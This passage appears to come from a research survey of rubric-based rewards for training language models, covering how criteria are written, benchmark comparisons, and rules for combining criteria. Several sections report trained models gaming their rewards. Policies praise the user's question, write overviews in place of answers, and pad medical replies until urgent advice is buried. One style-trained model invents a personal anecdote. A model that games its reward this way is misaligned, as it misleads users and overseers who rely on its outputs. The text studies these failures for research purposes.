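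More often, a language model writes the criteria from a reference answer. One of the medical questions used by Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and fewer for details such as showing the steps. A judge with this list needs much less medical knowledge than the author of the answer. But the judge will mark down a sound answer that recommends a different dose, and a mistake in the reference answer can become a criterion.

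A published paper can replace the reference answer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-4-Maverick read a research paper, describe the problem it addressed, and list 15 features that a good research plan would need. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut the list to 10. In one example, the problem is to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Half of the criteria test requirements stated in the problem, such as full automation, and the rest test things a planner would have to think of, such as deciding when to stop revising. The policy sees the problem but not the criteria, which makes judging a plan easier than writing one.

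A model asked to write a checklist from the user's instruction alone may simply restate the instruction as a list. To avoid this, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, first generated answers of varying quality with four models ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers and wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and the ones written directly from the instruction 38% of the time.

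*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search for information before it writes grading criteria. The model collects the facts that a correct answer needs and works out what separates surface knowledge from expert knowledge. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026), gives the example of a question on how much sugar to eat per day. The model looks up recommendations, distinguishes between definitions of sugar intake, and turns its findings into yes/no checks.

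All these rubrics stay the same while the policy changes. A criterion no longer separates good answers from bad ones once every rollout meets it, and the policy may find shortcuts that nobody foresaw. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore revises the rubrics while training a model to search the web and write research reports. Before training, a language model writes criteria based on search results. At every training step, it reads the latest rollouts for a prompt and adds criteria for new strengths and bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. The training program drops any criterion on which all the rollouts got the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most.

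Shan and Shao warn that changing the reward and the policy together can create feedback loops and let criteria drift away from their purpose. *AMARIS* (2026) limits the drift by keeping one set of criteria fixed, for essentials such as correctness, and revising only a second set. It also caps the total reward from the criteria.

### Ratings with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a judge model's scores are more useful for training when the judge has written criteria. They built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one for medicine and one for science, with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge used the prompt and the answer to give a rating from 1 to 10. The most successful rubric run used holistic scoring, which differs from the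 baseline only in that the judge also gets the rubric.

The rubric run scored higher by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so the improvement on GPQA is a few percentage points. The rubric run had a much smaller lead over a third kind of reward, in which the judge rated each answer against a reference answer.

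Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
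| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points over a plain rating. Showing it a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. The benefits of reference answers and rubrics therefore overlap, and a developer who already has good reference answers gains only about 4 points by turning them into rubrics.

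Every row below the first uses a graded reward, because a plain rating of 6 out of 10 gives partial credit just as a rubric score of 0.6 does. The table is therefore good evidence that written criteria help a judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge should return a graded score or a pass/fail verdict.

The choice of judge also weakens the HealthBench result. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards during training and graded the answers in the main test, so a policy could have scored well by learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly rather than how to give better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later used this model as its example of a weak judge. However, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics also helped with other judges. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, compared with 22.0% to 25.4% for policies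 trained on plain ratings.

### Who should write the criteria

The 1.1-point lead of model-written over physician-written rubrics may well be due to chance. It is still surprising that the physicians' rubrics had no advantage, because physicians also wrote the test criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) found a similar result when it trained on 7,034 medical questions, first with doctor-checked rubrics and then with automatically generated ones, which worked as well and sometimes slightly better. One suggested reason is that the automatic rubrics drew on principles from similar questions and so covered more topics, including risk assessment and next steps.

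Experts who read the criteria themselves do notice differences. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared rubrics from three models with a version revised by people and found the revised version generally stricter. Most of the revisions tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated criteria without knowing their source and found those from a consensus-building procedure more clinically relevant than those from a single model.

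Rubrics written by a small model can work nearly as well as those written by a much larger one. When Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics without reference answers, training with GPT-4o's rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, and training with Qwen-7B-Instruct's led to 31.9%. In another set of runs, full rubrics gave 37.2%, slightly more than the 34.9% from rubrics reduced to their essential criteria. Criteria about common mistakes made no difference, perhaps because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes the model being trained will make.

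Tailoring the criteria to the prompt seems to matter more. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Training with both specific criteria and general guidelines raised the share of test criteria its plans met from 12.0% to 29.7%. Without the specific criteria, the share rose only to 20.9%. Dropping the general guidelines instead, which cover faults such as vagueness and overlooked flaws, left it at 19.8%, apparently because a judge that checks only whether a plan mentions each required item is too easy to satisfy.

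The best rubric for training may not be the one used in the test. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* tried training on the rubrics that came with its benchmarks. According to 机器之心, rubrics written by GPT-5, Gemini or the policy itself gave better results on several of those benchmarks.

### Checklists compared with preference models and imitation

Preference models are the established way to get a reward for tasks without a checker. Viswanathan and colleagues compared them with checklists as a reward for following instructions. They wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and sampled two answers to each instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer on every checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores for each item to reduce noise. Where a program could test an item, such as whether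 a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

They trained the model with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. They used the scores to pick the better answer in each pair and to select the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist item. GRPO would instead use the scores as rewards. The table shows results in percent. The judge without a checklist uses the same model and nearly the same prompt as the judge with one.

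| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork preference model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only method that never made the model worse. Its largest gain, 6 points, came on InFoBench, which resembles a checklist because it counts how many requirements an answer meets. On IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer satisfies every constraint, it gained almost nothing under strict marking and 2.3 points under looser marking. The preference model did better in the last two columns, which show win rates against GPT-4 on general requests. Its lead on AlpacaEval was large, but correcting for answer length removed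 about half of it. The paper's title is too strong, because checklists were better for following detailed instructions but the best preference model was better for general helpfulness.

One of the paper's examples suggests why a checklist helps a judge. A user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?". Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With two checklist items, whether the text is in Spanish and whether it translates the sentence accurately, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 points and the fragments 0.

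Checklists also led to their own form of reward hacking. Early in the project, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist that required the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The evidence on imitation is mixed. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, imitating expert answers gave the lowest score. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, imitation cut the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 3.4%, but the plans being imitated were vague summaries that themselves met only 24.1%. Viswanathan and colleagues found that imitation did better than checklists on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Training it to imitate ordinary conversations raised its FollowBench score from 38.8% to 55.8%, while training on checklists raised it to 51.7%.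 Rubrics may work best on a model that already produces reasonable answers for the judge to compare.

### Better writing, weaker instruction-following

Huang and colleagues wanted to train qualities that are even harder to define, such as emotional expressiveness and a style that does not sound like a chatbot. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, which is higher than the average for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Its score on one of the benchmarks, Judgemark, rose by 13 points, and the average gain on the other six was 3.9.

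Huang and colleagues compared their results only with models that did not have this training, so the experiment can't show whether a preference model or a plain rating would have done as well with the same data. They did find that rubrics for different qualities can conflict. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered scores on two instruction-following benchmarks by about 6 points each, while training only on instruction-following lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2 points. They reduced the conflict by training in stages, starting with instruction-following.

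Huang and colleagues' final model still lost 1.9 points on IFEval. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the released model independently and also found drops on IFEval and a similar benchmark, alongside gains on open-ended ones. That paper reports that combining rubrics with programs that check hard constraints improved the same starting model on every benchmark. Huang and colleagues also say that their model kept its reasoning ability. Its average on five reasoning benchmarks barely changed, but that average includes a 4-point gain on the 2024 AIME and a 4-point loss on LiveCodeBench.

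The rubric for this style rewards a calm voice, concrete sensory details and no trace of "AI-speak", but it has no criterion for truth, so it can also reward false answers. In one sample, the models were asked when they had felt most alive. The original model replied that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user reflect on theirs. The trained model described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, which works as fiction but is a false answer to the question.

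The policy also learned to exploit the rubrics early in training. The researchers examined rollouts with suspiciously high rewards and found answers containing praise for the user's question or for the answer itself. They added a filter that gave any such answer a reward of 0, regardless of its other merits, and training became stable enough to run longer.

### Research reports and changing criteria

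DR Tulu tests rubrics on a long task, in which a policy based on Qwen3-8B searches the web and scientific papers and writes a report with citations. The policy first imitated about 16,000 examples from GPT-5, then trained with rubric rewards on about 9,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The full run took 27,000 GPU hours.

| Benchmark | After imitation | After rubric training |
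|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 45.4 |

These are large gains for a model that had already learned from GPT-5, and they put it roughly level with OpenAI's Deep Research system at the time. But all four benchmarks use rubrics, and about 4,000 of the training prompts came with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues.

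In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, scores improved most when the criteria were based on web searches. After 500 steps, these rubrics had raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while rubrics written without searching had raised it to 55.6 and a single general rubric had left it almost unchanged. The whole gain from the search-based rubrics came from ScholarQA, which rose by 9 points, while the average of the other three benchmarks fell slightly. Those runs used only questions about scientific literature, so the broader gains of the full run probably required its wider mix of prompts, its longer training or both.

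Updating the criteria during training added up to 2 points over fixed search-based ones, and the gap grew as training went on. Shao and colleagues also trained with random rewards as a control, because Qwen models sometimes improve under rewards unrelated to quality. Both kinds of rubric beat the control. The policy also improved without a stronger model as its teacher. When Qwen3-8B both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, the ScholarQA score rose from 72.3 to 85.3 in 1,000 steps, though scores on the other three benchmarks rose by less than 2 points each.

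### Tests that use no rubric

Training on rubrics should raise a model's rubric scores, so a benchmark that also uses rubrics is weak evidence that its answers improved. In an extreme case, *RubricHub* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 110,000 model-written rubrics, and the model passed GPT-5 on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The model plausibly learned to cover the kinds of points that physicians put in their rubrics, which is useful, but it is unlikely to have learned more medicine than GPT-5.

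Questions with known answers provide an independent check on rubric training. Gunjal and colleagues' gain on GPQA is one example, but DR Tulu's gain is stronger evidence because its rubric training used only questions that call for long reports. Its average accuracy on three sets of short factual questions still rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of the improvement came from one set, WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. The gain suggests that the policy had become better at searching, and not only at writing reports that a judge scores highly.

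The researchers also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about genetic variants that cause rare diseases. DR Tulu recovered more of the facts the experts had listed than Qwen3-8B did with the same search tools, but fewer than systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini. The Qwen3-8B baseline had skipped both the imitation stage and the rubric training, so DR Tulu's gain over it can't be attributed to the rubrics alone.

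*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* also started from Qwen3-8B and used only 1,000 training prompts per round. 机器之心 reports that the model scored 57.3% on GPQA when trained with rubrics written by Gemini, 1.3 points above the best earlier system in the comparison. After three rounds of training with rubrics it wrote itself, the model scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, 3.7 points above the best earlier system. The earlier systems had trained on different data, so these margins only roughly show how much the rubrics helped.

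The self-written rubrics did not improve steadily. The average over six benchmarks was 60.8 after the first round, 60.2 after the second and 61.2 after the third. With further rounds, the reward could keep rising while performance collapsed.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger gain on scientific questions, up to 7.4 points over the model before training. Besides using the rubric for the reward, its method groups the criteria by the ability they test and trains the policy more on the abilities where it is weak.

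Researchers can have new judges rate open-ended answers without the training rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two such judges because a policy's score on its own training rubric is bound to rise and is uninformative by itself. The policy rewrites search queries, and a separate model answers the question from the passages found. The baseline reward measured only the quality of the search results, and the other runs added a rubric score. Adding the rubric score raised one new judge's average rating from 0.637 to 0.648 when the answering model read three passages, and from 0.644 to 0.654 when it read ten. These gains are tiny, but they appeared with both judges and with all three rubric weights tested. The comparison is also unusually informative because the baseline used no rubric at all.

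### What experts preferred

Goel and colleagues ran the most careful human evaluation among the main experiments. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on research problems from 6,872 machine learning papers, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Then 25 experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 new problems. Three experts judged each pair, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

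The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the other plan twice. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The experts also judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan.

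| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Longer plans can't explain the preference, because the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words and the untrained model almost always stayed within that limit too. But the trained model did fit more into its plans, and the experts noticed. The likely cause is that the judge failed to detect that the plans were using money and effort less efficiently, even though efficiency was one of the guidelines it applied. Its scores on that guideline kept rising, while those from Claude-4-Sonnet, which the researchers used as an outside check, fell.

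Overall scores followed a similar pattern after about 120 steps. The training judge's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer kept pace, and the plans began to fill with unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. Their good result with human experts depended partly on using a stronger judge to decide when to stop training. The developer of the strongest model would not have such a judge.

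No humans rated the plans for medical research or for recent preprints in other fields. Three frontier models graded those plans against rubrics and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%. When the same models compared machine learning plans using the instructions given to human experts, their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' verdict, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such verdicts can still show an average improvement across many plans, but they are unreliable for any single plan.

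The strongest 2026 result judged by experts comes from medicine and a much more capable model. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a model in simulated clinical encounters, and clinicians blindly compared it with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 97 cases. They preferred the trained model's management plan in 75.3% of cases. On empathy and tone, they preferred the trained model in 29.9% of cases and Gemini in 8.2%, and saw no difference in the rest. Ties were also common on safety because both models rarely gave unsafe advice. The clinicians' preferences agreed with an automatic grader's rubric scores, which were also higher for the trained model.

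The experts noticed an improvement, which is better evidence than a higher rubric score. But neither study asked them to compare a rubric-trained model with one trained on another reward, so training on a plain rating from the same judge, or on a pass/fail verdict, might have produced some of the same improvement.

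## Experiments that change only how the criteria are combined

A few researchers have trained the same model several times on the same prompts and criteria, changing only the rule that turns verdicts into a reward. These experiments directly compare pass/fail with partial credit on rubric tasks, which the studies of plain ratings and preference models did not do. All-or-nothing scoring did best on instruction-following. In medicine, the plain weighted sum made answers less appropriate, and several other rules, some graded and some pass/fail, did less damage.

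### Strict scoring for instructions

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with three different rewards: all-or-nothing scoring, the share of criteria met, and the average of the two. They tested the results on AdvancedIF, their benchmark of 1,645 conversations with criteria written by experts. It has separate parts for complicated single requests, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and system prompts, in which a developer sets standing rules for the model. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every criterion.

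| Reward | Single request | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Training with all-or-nothing scoring beat training on the share of criteria met by 4.5 points. But as He and colleagues remark, such benchmarks also use all-or-nothing scoring. A policy that independently meets each of seven criteria 90% of the time meets all seven on only 48% of prompts. The paper doesn't report the share of criteria each model met, and the model trained on that share might have scored higher by that measure.

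He et al. also suggest that partial credit lets more of the judge's mistakes into the reward. This is plausible, because when an answer still fails some criteria, misjudging a single criterion usually doesn't change an all-or-nothing score. Their judge's agreement with human experts was far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.728.

Some of the figures look wrong. The mixed reward's three scores average 52.8, which would put it last, but its reported average is 55.7, the same as its score for single requests. The model trained on the share of criteria met has by far the best score on earlier instructions, yet does worse on single requests than the untrained model. Its two scores may be swapped, because every other model in the paper does better on single requests than on earlier instructions. If so, all-or-nothing scoring led in every part. The average lead of all-or-nothing scoring over the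 share of criteria met is the same either way, but the mixed reward's rank is uncertain, and He and colleagues call the whole comparison preliminary.

### Two constraints of unequal difficulty

Shang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with a checker instead of a judge. They added the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using a reward of either 0.5 for each constraint met, or 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

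When the model started out much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the two starting probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work well. The same pattern appeared with a Llama model and an OLMo model. It fits the stalling theorem, in which a common, mediocre answer draws probability away from a rare, better one.

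The binary reward was much less dependable than this suggests. In the setting with unequal constraints, it succeeded in about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither constraint. Each step sampled 1,536 answers, so if one answer in a thousand meets both constraints, a step contains only one or two successes. Whether the model starts to learn then depends on luck. Shang and colleagues saw runs diverge from each other even with the same random seed, because of small differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

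Unequal starting probabilities don't always cause a stall. With some other pairs of constraints, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, although one was much harder at first. The binary reward also worked for some of these pairs but failed for others, often because the model almost never met both constraints at the start. A developer therefore can't choose the reward from the starting probabilities alone. Tracking each constraint separately during training would at least reveal a stall. The average reward can hide one, because a policy that always meets one constraint and never the other earns a steady 0.5 under partial credit.

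### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the most thorough comparison, on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, with rubrics of around 30 criteria each. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and combined the criteria with the usual weighted sum. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

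They then graded the model against two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set contains the criteria written for each conversation and gives the usual HealthBench score, which the researchers call coverage. The second is a smaller set that physicians agreed on and that applies across conversations, with criteria such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept the second set out of training and call the score on it appropriateness.

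Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer looking only at the usual score would have seen an improvement. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation. One of these criteria was that a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another case, the model did not advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

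The same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded answers on both sets of criteria, so the opposite trends come from differences between the criteria, not from a change of judge. On HealthBench's test of judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. A judge from the same family as the one used in training also recorded a loss of appropriateness, but of only 8 points.

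Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. The researchers repeated the training, saved the model every 50 steps, and measured appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts. It fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8.

### How cheap criteria replace an important one

The ambulance example shows how a weighted sum allows this. Answer B loses 5 points for never mentioning an ambulance but regains them with advice on breathing, a defibrillator and clues to the cause. A model can easily add that advice to almost any answer about a collapse, whereas recognizing an emergency and putting the right instruction first requires judgment about the case.

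The incentive follows from the formula. Let p_i be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, w_i its weight and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = (w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + … ) / W

and its derivative with respect to p_i is

w_i / W

Meeting a criterion more often therefore always pays the same, however badly the rest of the answer fails.

Now suppose that some criteria form a bundle, which earns its combined weight w_B only if the answer meets all of them. If the policy meets the criteria independently, the expected reward from the bundle is w_B/W times the product of their probabilities. The derivative for one criterion is then

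(w_B / W) × (the product of p_j over the other criteria in the bundle)

so meeting a criterion pays in proportion to the chance that the answer meets all the others in its bundle.

Suppose the policy mentions an ambulance in 10% of its answers and meets each of the other three criteria in 80%. The table shows how much the expected reward rises when the policy meets one criterion 10 percentage points more often.

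| Criterion | Weighted sum | All four in one bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Check breathing | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Find a defibrillator | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Look for clues | 0.010 | 0.006 |

Mentioning the ambulance adds about the same reward under both rules, but extra advice adds much less in a bundle because the answer usually fails anyway. This calculation describes the reward and doesn't prove where training will end up. Bundling can also weaken the incentive to mention the ambulance. If the policy met each of the other three criteria only 10% of the time, a policy that had learned to mention the ambulance would gain almost no reward in the bundle by doing so more often.

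Bundling also can't rank answer A, which mentions only the ambulance, above answer B. With all four criteria in one bundle, both answers score 0. If the ambulance criterion is bundled with checking breathing, and the other two criteria form a second bundle, A scores 0 and B scores 0.3. Bundling changes how much reward the next improvement earns, and its success depends on grouping the right criteria.

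Before any training, the researchers checked the incentive on real rubrics by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Paraphrasing the answers without changing their meaning raised the reward by about 1 point under each rule, so changes of that size mean little.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in bundles | Rewritten bundles |
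|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, name one more item, and still get a much higher reward. Bundling the criteria removed the reward for naming an item but did not make deleting the key advice reduce the reward any further.

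The rewritten bundles are the paper's own method, ProRubric. Before training, a language model groups each rubric's criteria into two to five bundles and rewrites each bundle as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, such as "fails if the answer presents an emergency as non-urgent." The judge then passes or fails each bundle as a whole, and the reward is the weighted share of bundles passed.

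### The same rubric under different rules

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of these rules and several others. The scores in the table are averages over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in bundles, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
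| Rewritten bundles, pass/fail | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten bundles, four-level score | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten bundle for the whole rubric | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |

Bundling the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points over the weighted sum. Scoring the same list holistically, without bundles, raised it by 10.7 points. Both methods also raised coverage, so the gains in appropriateness did not come from learning less.

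Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The researchers also tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but these changes didn't help either. In the ambulance example, tripling the ambulance's weight would put A ahead by 0.75 to 0.25. But in a rubric of 30 criteria, only about four were critical. If the original weights were equal, the less important criteria would still make up most of the total weight after the tripling.

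Two rows come closest to a direct test of partial credit. Giving each bundle a score from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail changed appropriateness by only half a point, well within the variation between seeds. The researchers therefore do not claim strict bundles are better than graded ones. Under all the better rules, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

The run with a single bundle is close to all-or-nothing scoring, because the judge gives one pass or fail for the whole answer. About two thirds of its rollout groups tied. Its appropriateness matched that of the other bundled runs, but its coverage was about 1.5 points lower, which may reflect the weaker training signal. A strict check of 30 separate criteria would probably produce even more ties, since a judge reading one general description can overlook a minor omission.

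None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The larger Qwen3-8B's score also fell, from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with rewritten bundles and 47.6 with holistic scoring. The untrained models start high partly because they write short, cautious answers that omit much of what the detailed criteria require. But the 17-point loss with rewritten bundles is large, and training with them still made answers more than three times as long.

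One cause is that the points from each bundle are still added together. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rewritten rubric has bundles for recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails the emergency bundle and passes the others gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

One change unrelated to the combining rule also helped. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and gave it as much weight as an average bundle. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as bundling did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with rewritten bundles. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.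 The result still supports the explanation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which attributes similar failures to rubrics that omit important faults. Missing criteria and the weighted sum probably both contributed to the failures here.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point also limited the damage. With a moderate penalty, rewritten bundles reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum stayed at 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty raised the weighted sum to 49.3, but mainly because the model changed so little.

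The best medical result came from training the 4-billion-parameter model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. The trained model reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and matched the coverage of rewritten bundles. The same kind of rubric can therefore select good examples even where a weighted sum of its criteria is a poor training reward. However, imitation lowered accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

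### Vetoes and prerequisites

A veto deals with a critical omission more directly than a bundle does. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates a weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, however well it does on the other criteria. If the ambulance is the essential criterion, A keeps its 0.5 and B gets 0.

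Developers can also use vetoes against known tricks. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria aimed at reward hacking and sets the reward to zero if an answer violates any of them, regardless of its other credit. In *Anchor* (2026), agents change business records, and an agent that changes none of the relevant records gets 0. Without this rule, it would earn partial credit for doing nothing, because some constraints already hold before it starts.

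With a veto, one wrong verdict can reduce a good answer's reward to 0. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, about 23% of perfect answers get 0. Vetoes also bring back ties on hard prompts, since every answer that misses an essential criterion gets the same score.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule for criteria that depend on one another. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A language model draws these dependencies as a graph before training. If q is the estimated probability that an answer meets a prerequisite, credit for the dependent criterion is multiplied by

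q + (1 − q)λ

where λ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all.

If calling an ambulance is a strong prerequisite for the other three criteria, A still scores 0.5 but B scores only 0.1. If an answer meets all four criteria but the judge is only 50% sure that it meets the ambulance criterion, that criterion contributes 0.25 and the others keep 60% of their 0.5, for a total of 0.55. A hard gate would give that answer either full credit or nothing, depending on the judge's verdict.

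The difference affected the training results. Lv and colleagues compared a weighted sum, a hard gate and their graph on two models, using benchmarks of medical advice, writing and legal work. The table shows scores averaged over three runs.

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum on every benchmark with both models, which is good evidence against using strict dependencies when the judge is uncertain. The evidence that the graph makes answers better is weaker, because HealthBench and WritingBench also grade against lists of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that coverage on HealthBench can rise while appropriateness falls sharply, and Lv and colleagues did not measure appropriateness separately in their main comparison.

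### Weights and confidence

Another approach keeps the criteria separate and adjusts how much each one counts. Choosing the weights more carefully seems to make little difference. *RUBAS* compared weights that the judge generated for each task with one fixed set, and the fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety across all three models. The new weights in the medical experiment also failed.

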